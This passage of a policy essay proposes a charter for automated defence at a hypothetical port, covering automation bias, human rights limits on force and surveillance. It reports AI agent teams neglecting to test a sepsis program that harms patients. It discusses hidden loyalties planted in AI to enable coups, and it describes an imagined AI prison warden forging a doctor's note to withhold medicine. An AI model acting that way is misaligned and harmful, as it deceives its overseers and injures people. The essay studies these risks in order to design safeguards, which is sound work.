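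No lives depended on these answers, so real operators might be more careful or more frightened. The participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably protected them from some automation bias. An officer whose screen already shows a red box marked "hostile" lacks that protection. Where there is time, the port should show officers the video before the software's label.

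### What investigators have found about Minab

The cadet study could not measure another form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. This may have contributed to the deaths at the primary school in Minab, Iran, early in the war. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials wanted to delay its release until after the elections at the earliest.

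Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said that the site was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it entered the Maven targeting software, and that it later appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had used Maven to finish in minutes much of the target preparation that once took hours. Some staff relied too heavily on its AI and expected it to flag outdated information, though it remains unclear why.

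People also missed chances to catch the error. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped identify priority targets and select weapons, but it is describing the whole campaign rather than this strike. In March, former military officials blamed humans rather than AI, pointing to stale data that people had fed into Maven, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is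 no evidence that its software was at fault. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a duty that applies whatever the software recommended.

The anonymous accounts support the narrower conclusion that some staff relied on Maven for a check it was not making. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to reject a target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies. The feature is useful, but it could make staff even more confident that someone else has checked. For every target that people prepare in advance, the port's charter should require a named officer to confirm what is there now, and should cancel the approval if nobody has looked recently.

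### From approval to monitoring

While the Minab investigation was under way, the Pentagon approved the revised targeting doctrine without public disclosure, as NDTV reported in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person starts each action, and an expected future in which AI starts actions and humans monitor them.

The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says depending on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

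Being "in charge" can mean approving every strike or only watching a screen and being able to veto, and the Patriot crews of 2003 were in charge in the second, weaker sense. Someone can also decide that a particular choice is not "critical" enough to need a human. A charter should specify what happens if the operator does nothing, because such a rule is harder to reinterpret.

### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents

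The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in June that the department was building a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. Nobody can follow everything such a network does, so a supervisor will depend on agents to catch one another's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that agents often fail to catch these mistakes.

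The researchers compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the finished software showed which goal had taken priority. Each team had a manager and eight coders, who worked on separate parts of the program.

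Tests of a single agent are a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less with two less capable models. On another task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

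Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program on real data, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but for much less on the news task. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. People do something similar when everyone at an accident assumes somebody else has called an ambulance.

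The teams did better when one agent was the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. On the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager raised it by about 32 points and was the most reliable remedy overall. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was responsible for the whole system.

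The study covered only Claude models and no military work, so its figures may not apply to weapons. But the port divides its work in a similar way. One agent might track objects, another might assign interceptors and a third might summarise the situation for the officer, without any of them checking whether an object is an air ambulance. The port should have a safety agent that checks the whole engagement and can halt it but not start it. A named officer should be responsible for supervising that agent, and the reviewers should test all the agents together before approving them.

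### The port's time budget

The earlier examples gave the port 200 seconds, because its cameras detected the drones 10 kilometres away. On a foggy night, the cameras might not detect a drone until it is 3 kilometres away. At 50 metres a second, it arrives in 60 seconds. An officer who needs 10 seconds for each decision can make six in that time, so an attack by 20 drones requires four officers. The port has three on each watch, who could approve 18 interceptions.

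Even this is too optimistic, because an interceptor needs time to reach its target. If that takes 20 seconds, only 40 seconds remain for decisions. Each officer can approve four interceptions, and the port needs five officers. The calculation for other attacks is similar:

*decisions per officer = (detection distance ÷ drone speed − interceptor flight time) ÷ seconds per decision*

The result is rounded down. Dividing the number of drones by it and rounding up gives the number of officers needed. Better sensors can greatly reduce that number. If the cameras could see 6 kilometres, each officer could make ten decisions and two officers would be enough. But no form of control helps if a drone is not detected. The drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 went undetected, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone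 strike*.

The port can also change what the officers decide. The table assumes 20 drones, 40 seconds for decisions and enough interceptors for all the drones.

| Rule | Drones the port can engage | What an officer can check |
|---|---|---|
| One officer approves each interception | 4 | Each of those drones for 10 seconds |
| Five officers approve each interception | 20 | Each drone for 10 seconds |
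| One officer approves the whole group | 20 | The group as a whole, before launch |
| The interceptors act unless one officer stops them | 20 | Each drone for 2 seconds, or the whole scene for 40 |
| Prior limits, with no supervision | 20 | Nothing once the attack begins |

Employing five officers around the clock is expensive, and they would have to avoid choosing the same drone. Approving the drones as a group takes only one decision, but it might endanger an aircraft that arrives afterwards. A veto over each drone is nearly worthless when the officer has only two seconds to decide on each. A veto is more useful if the officer watches the whole scene for anything with people in it and can halt every interceptor with one button.

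### When waiting costs lives

If one officer has to approve every interception, 16 of the 20 drones get through, and people near the depot may die. After the shootings of 2003, Patriot crews faced the same problem because they needed specific permission from the Air Force before firing. According to Hawley, whom Bode and Watts cite, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond.

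Human hesitation can be deadly even when there is plenty of time. In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate Stark watched an Iraqi jet for an hour, and the captain decided not to fire on it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot. In July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, four minutes after it appeared on the radar.

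Sources disagree about how the Vincennes crew went wrong. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Bode and Watts, drawing on the Pentagon's investigation, write that Aegis could not determine aircraft types. It showed the plane climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. This account is more convincing because it identifies the information the crew misread. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data and did not fire because the plane wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. Better displays and training might have saved the airliner, but automating the decision to fire would not necessarily have done so.

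The danger of letting the port's interceptors act alone depends heavily on how long they stay armed. Suppose five crewed aircraft cross the harbour during each ten-hour night, and the software would mistakenly attack one in a thousand. If the interceptors were armed all night, every night, they would attack almost two crewed aircraft a year. If officers armed them only ten times a year, for six minutes each time, a crewed aircraft would cross while they were armed once every two years on average. The interceptors would then make an average of one mistake every 2,000 years. The software would probably do worse amid the confusion of an attack, but even a tenfold increase in errors would mean one mistake every 200 years.

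This is a strong argument for letting the system fire on uncrewed aircraft under human supervision with a veto, provided the limits are tight. The two officers who arm the interceptors should arm them for only six minutes and one stretch of water at a time, and renew the order if the attack continues. Another officer should have the sole job of watching for aircraft with people in them, with the power to halt everything. An interceptor that loses its radio link should break off. An attacker could exploit this by jamming the link, so the port also needs a backup. Against boats with crews, the weapons should fire only with the three key-holders' approval, and should hold fire if the key-holders don't answer.

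The officers will get worse at supervising if the software is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An officer who has watched a thousand correct interceptions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The port should run regular drills with the weapons disarmed, in which some recommendations are wrong and some simulated threats trigger no alarm. It should record how many of each kind of error the officers catch, and how often they stop a correct interception. Officers who miss most of the planted errors need more training before they go back on watch.

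## Setting limits that protect people's rights

A charter has to forbid some shots even when they would hit their intended target. It does this through rights-based limits, which protect a person's rights and hold even where crossing them would make the port safer. Better sensors and supervision reduce mistakes, but a well-trained officer who can halt every interceptor in time may still not know whether a shot at a particular person would be lawful.

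### Rules for war and rules for police

Two bodies of international law govern the use of force against people. The law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, says human rights law applies in both peace and war, though a few states dispute this.

Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters simply because they are enemy fighters, but three rules restrain them. Distinction requires soldiers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and never to aim at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and choosing a less destructive weapon.

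Human rights law is meant to protect people from their own state, so it treats killing as an exception that the state must justify. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. The comment allows police to use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. Soldiers doing police work must follow the same rule.

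The main practical difference, explained in an ICRC report on a 2012 meeting of experts, is that the law presumes attacking a fighter in war is necessary, while police must show that force was necessary each time they use it. Police must also make an arrest without lethal force where they can. The first example below, a lone sleeping fighter, is one of the cases put to the experts.

| Act | Law of armed conflict | Human rights law |
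|---|---|---|
| Shooting an enemy fighter who is asleep | Generally lawful, though some lawyers would require capture where it is easy | Unlawful if police can make an arrest |
| Shooting an unarmed suspect who runs away | Lawful only if the suspect is a fighter who has not surrendered | Unlawful unless the escape puts lives in serious and imminent danger |
| Firing on a crew taking drones to a hostile barge | Probably lawful, if the risk to bystanders is not excessive | Unlawful unless the threat to life is imminent and nothing else will stop it |
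| Using tear gas | Forbidden as a method of warfare | Allowed if less harmful means have failed |

The rules of war are looser about killing than human rights law is, so an administration has a motive to call its opponents an enemy force. But whether an armed conflict exists depends on facts. Fighting between two states is enough, but fighting with an armed group counts only if it is fairly intense and the group is organised. A gang that shoots at the harbour once does not meet that test. The port's charter should therefore make human rights law the default. The port's forces should apply the rules of war only after the national government has found that an armed conflict exists, and only against people taking part in it. Courts should be able to review the government's finding.

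This default barely restricts the port in its most urgent case. Shooting down an uncrewed drone kills no one, so under either body of law officers may stop 40 of them heading for a staffed fuel depot, as long as the debris does not endanger people below.

The choice also affects what the software has to determine. In war, it has to determine whether someone is a fighter, but in policing it has to determine what someone is about to do and whether anything short of shooting would stop them. The port's reviewers should not assume that a model trained to recognise fighters can also do what policing requires.

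### The passengers on a hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed without a fight. The German parliament had this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind when it passed a law in 2005 that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft. The minister could do so only if someone meant to use the aircraft to kill people and there was no other way to stop them.

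Six people, including frequent flyers, challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void. The judges held that a state that kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as mere objects of a rescue operation. This violates human dignity, which the German constitution protects without exception. The judges rejected the argument that the passengers would soon die anyway, because people have the same right to life however long they have left to live. They also rejected the idea that passengers consent to such a death by boarding a plane, calling it a preposterous fiction.

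They also doubted that a minister could know enough. A pilots' association told them that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside an airliner, and that guesses about a hijacker's aims usually can't be confirmed until the end. Messages from the cabin have to go through the cockpit to reach the ground, and the situation may change within seconds.

Suppose an airliner with 150 people aboard is heading for a terminal with 2,000 people in it, and a crash would kill them all. Shooting it down would kill the 150 aboard. If the chance that the hijackers mean to crash is *p*, holding fire would lead to 2,150 × *p* deaths on average. A system designed to minimise expected deaths would fire once *p* passed about 7 percent, when the passengers still had a 93 percent chance of landing alive. Under the German ruling, no value of *p* justifies shooting the plane down. A charter that follows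 the ruling must keep passengers' lives out of any such calculation, and the software must treat an aircraft as carrying innocent people unless there is good evidence that it is not.

The judges had no such objection to using force against an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers. Attackers can choose to turn away or land, so a state that shoots them down is holding them responsible for their own choice. The judges still struck down the whole law because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in this kind of disaster relief.

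At *p* = 100 percent, the limit leaves 2,000 people to die. The judges left open what might apply in a war, or to an attack meant to destroy the state itself. In 2007 Defence Minister Franz Josef Jung said he would give the order anyway, citing an emergency above the law, and an association of fighter crews urged its members to refuse. The interceptors have no crews who could refuse, so the port has to build the refusal into their software.

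### Israel's conditions for targeted killing

During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israel's armed forces killed people they identified as members of terrorist organisations in the West Bank and Gaza. Human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to stop the practice. By their count, such strikes had killed nearly 300 targets and about 150 bystanders by the end of 2005.

*Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch, December 2006) held that international law permits some targeted killings and forbids others. The court treated the fighting as an armed conflict but classed the targets as civilians, who lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It read direct part broadly enough to include someone who plans attacks or drives ammunition to where fighters will use it, but not someone who sells the fighters food or gives them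 money. A person who took part once and then left the group regains protection, but a member resting between attacks does not.

The court then set four conditions. The army needs well-founded information about who the target is and what that person has done. It may not kill someone it could arrest without too much risk to its soldiers. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. An independent investigation must follow the strike. In Barak's example, soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from a porch even if a neighbour is hurt, but they may not bomb the building and harm dozens of residents.

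The evidence condition would be hard for a machine to meet. If software assigns 95 percent confidence to each of 200 names on a list, about ten are probably the wrong people, and the scores alone don't show which ten. For each person, the port should require evidence that an officer can check. Each listing should also expire, because people leave armed groups. The investigation requires records that the unit under investigation cannot alter, including which software version was used and what the officers saw.

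With the arrest condition, the judges applied a rule typical of policing to an armed conflict. Its weakness is that the army decides beforehand whether an arrest is too dangerous, often based on secret intelligence. Uncrewed vehicles may strengthen the condition, because if robots can block a road or surround a house, a commander can no longer argue that an arrest would get soldiers killed.

### Gibraltar: guesses that became certainties

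In March 1988, British authorities expected three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar. Soldiers from the SAS, a British special forces unit, went there to help the police arrest the three. The soldiers' rules let them open fire only if someone was about to endanger life and there was no other way to prevent it.

The suspects crossed the border on 6 March, two days before the ceremony, and parked a car. A bomb-disposal adviser looked at it briefly from outside, noticed an aerial that seemed out of place, and reported a suspected car bomb. But the soldiers believed there was definitely a bomb and that any of the three suspects could set it off by pressing one button. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers shot all three dead, hitting one sixteen times. None of the suspects had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.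 Investigators later found the explosives in Spain.

The European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) cleared the four soldiers because they honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But the court found, by ten votes to nine, that the operation as a whole had violated the right to life. The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border, made too little allowance for the possibility that they were wrong, and passed guesses to the soldiers as facts. The soldiers had also trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

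The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was judging with hindsight. They argued that there might not have been enough evidence to hold the suspects at the border, and that the suspects could have come back later. An inquest jury in Gibraltar had found the killings lawful by nine to two. The blame for this operation is therefore debatable, but the dissenters, like the majority, examined how the authorities had planned it as well as the shooting itself.

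A team of AI agents could repeat the mistake much faster. Suppose four guesses are each 80 percent likely to be right: the car holds a bomb, it is radio-controlled, a suspect is carrying the button, and the suspect will press it. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all four are right is only 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An agent that treats each guess as certain would report 100 percent. In the port, every warning should therefore still include its original uncertainty, the evidence for it and the most likely innocent explanation when it reaches the person who decides. The software should also reassess the threat after each shot, so that it stops firing when the danger ends.

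### What an emergency can suspend

Under the International Covenant, governments may suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. They must proclaim the emergency officially, take only the measures it strictly requires and inform the other member states. They can then restrict movement, public assembly and privacy further than usual. They can never suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought, nor can they punish people for acts that were legal at the time.

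The European Convention on Human Rights makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war, but no European state had used that exception by the time of the ICRC report. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no clause that lets states suspend rights, and the commission that oversees it concluded in 1995 that states therefore cannot suspend any of the rights in it.

A right that cannot be suspended in an emergency may still have limits. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that police may kill an attacker as a last resort, whether or not there is an emergency, whereas torture is never permitted. Emergency powers can therefore create new offences, such as breaking a curfew, without creating new grounds for killing. Officers may not fire on a boat for leaving the port during a curfew, even though leaving is illegal.

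Only the national government, not a city like the port, can suspend treaty rights. If the government does so, the port might close its quays or search ships on weaker grounds than usual. Any emergency mode in the port's software should have no access to the rules on lethal force. Such modes can stay on for a long time. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France suspended parts of the European Convention on Human Rights, and its state of emergency lasted almost two years.

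### When lawful records add up to surveillance

Privacy is among the rights that governments can restrict, and AI weakens it even without an emergency. A city is usually allowed to film a public square, keep a list of ferry passengers and store its own permits and payments, but until recently few people could combine these records. If the port has 2,000 cameras, they record 48,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all would take 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Residents had some privacy because nobody could afford to pay that many people. AI agents can search the video overnight, match it to the passenger lists and produce a diary for each of the 400,000 residents, showing whether they visited a clinic or met an opposition councillor.

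Courts have begun to treat combining records about a person as a separate intrusion from collecting them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of location records from a robbery suspect's phone company without a warrant. The company had collected every record lawfully. The US Supreme Court still held, by five to four, that police normally need a warrant for even a week of such records, because together they reveal so much of a person's life. Germany's constitutional court went further in 2023, in a case about police data-analysis software in Hesse and Hamburg. It ruled that automated analysis of data the police already hold can itself interfere with rights and needs its own legal justification.

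American law still leaves a large gap, because agencies can buy data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data bought from brokers.

This gap explains the dispute over NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026. It forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Critics think the surveillance ban adds little because it only repeats that agencies must obey the law, and much of that law predates AI. The memorandum does not stop an agency from buying records of a million people's movements and having a model search them if the law allows it, and it does not specify whose authorisation counts.

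EPIC, an American privacy group, points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. The earlier memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI outright, marked others as high-impact and set minimum safeguards. EPIC also objects that the new text mentions the privacy of "American citizens", although American privacy protections also cover many foreigners living in the country.

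The criticism about citizens is the weaker one, because a memorandum cannot repeal the Constitution or a statute, and the same passage also requires agencies to respect constitutional protections. The missing framework is more serious. The White House ordered a governance policy and a classified annex, which may contain safeguards. But like most such documents, the memorandum creates no right that a person under surveillance could enforce in court. Anthropic tried to fill part of the gap with a contractual limit on mass domestic surveillance.

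The port's charter should regulate searches as well as cameras. An agent should need a judge's order, naming the person, the purpose and the period, before it follows someone across cameras or combines records about them from different departments. Officers looking for a missing child could start at once and apply for the order within a day. The rule would barely affect air defence, because software that recognises drones and boats doesn't need residents' names.

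### The exemptions in European AI law

Europe's AI rules would not provide this protection for the port's defence force. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities will respect human rights law and democratic institutions.

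These exemptions exist because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because governments would probably not have accepted a convention that opened their intelligence services to outside review. Despite the exemptions, the European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions still apply to security services that use AI.

The AI Act's exemption for defence and national security covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes. The port's cameras also guide ships and help the police, so the port could not exempt the whole network by calling it a defence system. The Act allows police to use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent threat to life, and normally requires prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. But an administration could escape these conditions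 by building a second system and using it only for "national security". The port's charter should therefore apply its privacy rules to every system that can identify residents, whatever its purpose.

### Whether killing by machine offends dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject them even if they never hit the wrong person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have power over human life and death. A machine does not understand that it is ending a life, and perhaps no human has thought about the particular person it kills. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a more cautious position in its comment on the right to life, opposing autonomous weapons unless their users have established that the weapons comply with that right.

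The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger and can hold fire at the risk of their own destruction. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. If a machine would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten, anyone who insists on using soldiers has to explain to the families of the other five why keeping machines from killing mattered more than saving those lives.

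Older weapons also weaken the dignity argument. An artillery shell has no understanding, and the gunners who fire it may never learn whom it killed. If dignity required killers to see every victim, it would also rule out most of modern war.

But more accurate weapons won't necessarily save lives. Tests can show that software distinguishes a tank from a bus more reliably than a tired soldier does, but they are much less informative about whether it can distinguish a surrendering fighter from one reaching for a weapon. Cheaper and more precise weapons may also lead commanders to strike more often. For example, if 100 strikes kill 50 civilians, a weapon that halves the deaths per strike but leads to 300 strikes would kill 75.

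The German airliner judgment suggests a more practical form of the dignity argument. The judges accepted force against hijackers because the hijackers could end the danger by turning away. That justification fails if a machine gives no warning or cannot recognise that someone has given up. The port can test whether its machines do both. The argument also supports leaving force against people to the key-holders, since somebody should have considered whether this individual has to die. It does not apply to drones with nobody aboard, so accuracy should determine whether to use autonomous force against them.

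### A patrol boat and a fleeing smuggler

One night the port sends out an uncrewed patrol boat. It finds a speedboat carrying two people and a load of untaxed cigarettes, and the speedboat flees at 15 metres a second. The edge of the port's waters is 3 kilometres away, so the speedboat will cross it in 200 seconds. The patrol boat has a gun that could sink the speedboat.

The port may not fire on the smugglers. In a nearly identical example, the UN Human Rights Committee rules out lethal force against an escaping suspect who poses no serious and imminent threat. States accepted much the same limit at sea long before there were autonomous boats. In 1929 the US Coast Guard deliberately sank the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian ship smuggling rum, and one of the crew drowned. A joint commission later found the sinking unjustified, and the United States apologised and paid compensation. The patrol boat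 can follow and film the smugglers, order them to stop, and send their course to the national coastguard, and if they still escape, the port loses some tax revenue.

If the smugglers fired at a crewed patrol boat, the crew could shoot back to defend their lives. Nobody is aboard the uncrewed boat, so if it shot back, the port would be killing people to save equipment, which human rights law does not allow.

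Now the speedboat turns towards a passenger ferry 1,500 metres away and will reach it in 100 seconds. The smugglers may intend to ram the ferry or hide behind it. If they mean to ram it and nothing else will stop them, lethal force could be lawful. But the charter requires three key-holders to approve the shot, and a deputy may act only after two minutes, which is too late. The port should alert all five key-holders and their deputies when a chase begins, so that they are already watching the raw video if the boat turns. While the key-holders decide, the ferry can change course and the patrol boat can move between it and the speedboat.

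Thermal cameras then show eight people lying under a cover in the speedboat. The smugglers are carrying migrants as well as cigarettes. If these people have no part in the attack, the German ruling would forbid the port to sink the boat, even to save a ferry with 300 passengers. A shot at the engine might still be acceptable if it would probably stop the boat without killing anyone aboard. The software should have no option to sink a boat in that situation, and the charter should say so explicitly:

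*The port's forces may not use lethal force to stop an escape or protect property. They may use it against a person only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, and only after a warning where there is time for one. They may not deliberately kill people who have no part in an attack in order to save others. During an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict governs force against people taking part in it, but the port must still arrest them where it safely can.*

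## Preventing leaders from turning automated forces on their own people

The port's charter now allows lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. This rule protects residents only if the machines follow it even when ordered to break it. Automation removes many of the soldiers and officials who could refuse or stall an unlawful order, so the charter has to provide another check on such orders.

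### Six hours in Seoul

On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. His opponents controlled the National Assembly, the country's parliament, and he accused them of paralysing the state. Within about an hour, a military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. The outcome therefore depended on whether 151 members could get into the chamber and vote.

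About 280 soldiers reached the Assembly grounds, most of them by helicopter, while police blocked the gates. Members climbed over the fence and staff piled furniture against the doors. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak said he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order and had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of coming to the Assembly. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said a general had asked him to track down the politicians on a list and that he had not helped. Other soldiers dawdled, including some who stopped to eat noodles at a convenience store when they were supposed to go to the election commission.

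At about 1 a.m., 190 Assembly members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The judges credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026, a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

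Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented something much worse. If the soldiers had kept out 40 of the 190 members, the vote would have fallen one short of passing. The members had about two and a half hours to get in, and machines that obeyed every order could have sealed the building in minutes.

Human refusal is still an unreliable check. The South Korean commanders sent their troops to parliament, and most balked only at the orders that followed. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and in early June other soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. One person's refusal rarely stops a determined government, so it matters how many people refuse. If each of 200 soldiers has a 20 percent chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about 40 will refuse,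 and a leader has to expect that. But if 200 drones run the same software, they will probably all refuse or all obey.

### Forces loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, generalises this worry. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that dependence spreads power through a society. Once AI can do these people's jobs, a leader could replace them with systems that obey only that leader. Somebody at an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty that tests fail to find, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself. The plotters would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

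Automated forces can become too loyal to one person even if nobody is planning a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and has a legitimate reason to want machines that obey. Developers might train a system to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. In a war, officials may also deploy systems before anyone has checked them properly.

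The argument concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025, and nobody has yet staged such a coup. It also depends on armed forces handing whole units to machines. Forethought expects them to be cautious but thinks competition will push them into it anyway. The claim that reluctant people stop coups has better support. Events in Seoul support it, though the lawmakers who climbed the fence mattered as much as the colonel at the bridge. A drafter doesn't need to know how likely an AI-enabled coup is, because several of the safeguards cost little and also protect against theft and software faults.

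### Dividing the force

The appendix to the coup report proposes that no one person should control too many fully autonomous weapons, and Forethought describes two ways to arrange this. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general who wanted to use a large force would have to persuade many of them. Alternatively, a large group of machines could act together, but several people would have to approve any order given to it. A bigger change of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. Small separate groups preserve more of the old check, because each officer can still stall. Shared approval suits a fast attack better, and the port's key-holders already provide it.

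The port can use both. Its worst expected attack is 40 drones, and two officers have to arm the interceptors. If each officer may direct at most 20, the two together can send one interceptor against each drone, and the remaining 20 interceptors stay locked until a third officer joins them. The cap should cover any machine that could be used as a weapon, whatever it is called. Forethought would apply the same safeguards to general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a military force, and would closely supervise factories able to build such a force. If the port bought 200 delivery drones that could carry grenades, a cap that covered only interceptors would not limit how many of those drones one officer could use as weapons.

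Forethought's 2026 proposals add geofencing, which uses software to limit where a weapon can operate. Banning interceptors from flying over the town would leave it undefended, so the port could instead require them to stay above 50 metres over streets and squares. That is high enough to hit most incoming drones but too high to ram anyone. A drone flying at rooftop height would still get through. The map of protected streets should be behind the same coded lock as the target list, and key-holders should be able to enlarge the protected area but not shrink it. Because an attacker can fake satellite signals, each interceptor should also check its satellite position against its camera images.

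Buying from several suppliers protects against hidden loyalties. If one company wrote the software for 30 interceptors and another company wrote it for the other 30, a traitor at either company could turn at most half of them, and the port could use the other half to bring those down. Forethought points out that this fails if both companies used the same developer's AI to design their products. It also recommends a remote off-switch that works through simple fixed code, because a switch that depends on the AI's cooperation may fail when someone needs it. Several independent teams should then search for situations where the rules fail. Testing two systems instead of one would be expensive for the port, but it would still have 30 working interceptors if one supplier's software failed during an attack.

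A strong enough leader could remove all of these safeguards. Forethought agrees, but replies that some safeguards can't be removed without other people's consent, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. The second reply is speculative, though locks deter burglars in the same way. Removing safeguards also takes time and attracts attention, which gives others a chance to resist. In Seoul in 2024, the National Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after it was declared.

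### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Dividing the force among several commanders doesn't help if they all agree to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AIs to work loyally for the people they serve but refuse illegal instructions. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this helps their boss and the boss is unlikely to suffer for it.

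Governments should have to show that an AI agent follows the law before giving it a job such as prison warden, much as the American armed forces generally reject people with serious criminal convictions. The usual alternative, punishing lawbreakers afterwards, works partly because officials fear prison and lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues use an imagined American prison to show how this deterrent disappears when the official is an AI. A warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating constitutional rights, but may get nothing if the warden is an AI, because the AI is not a "person" under the statute, the staff it deceived are not liable, and the state may be immune.

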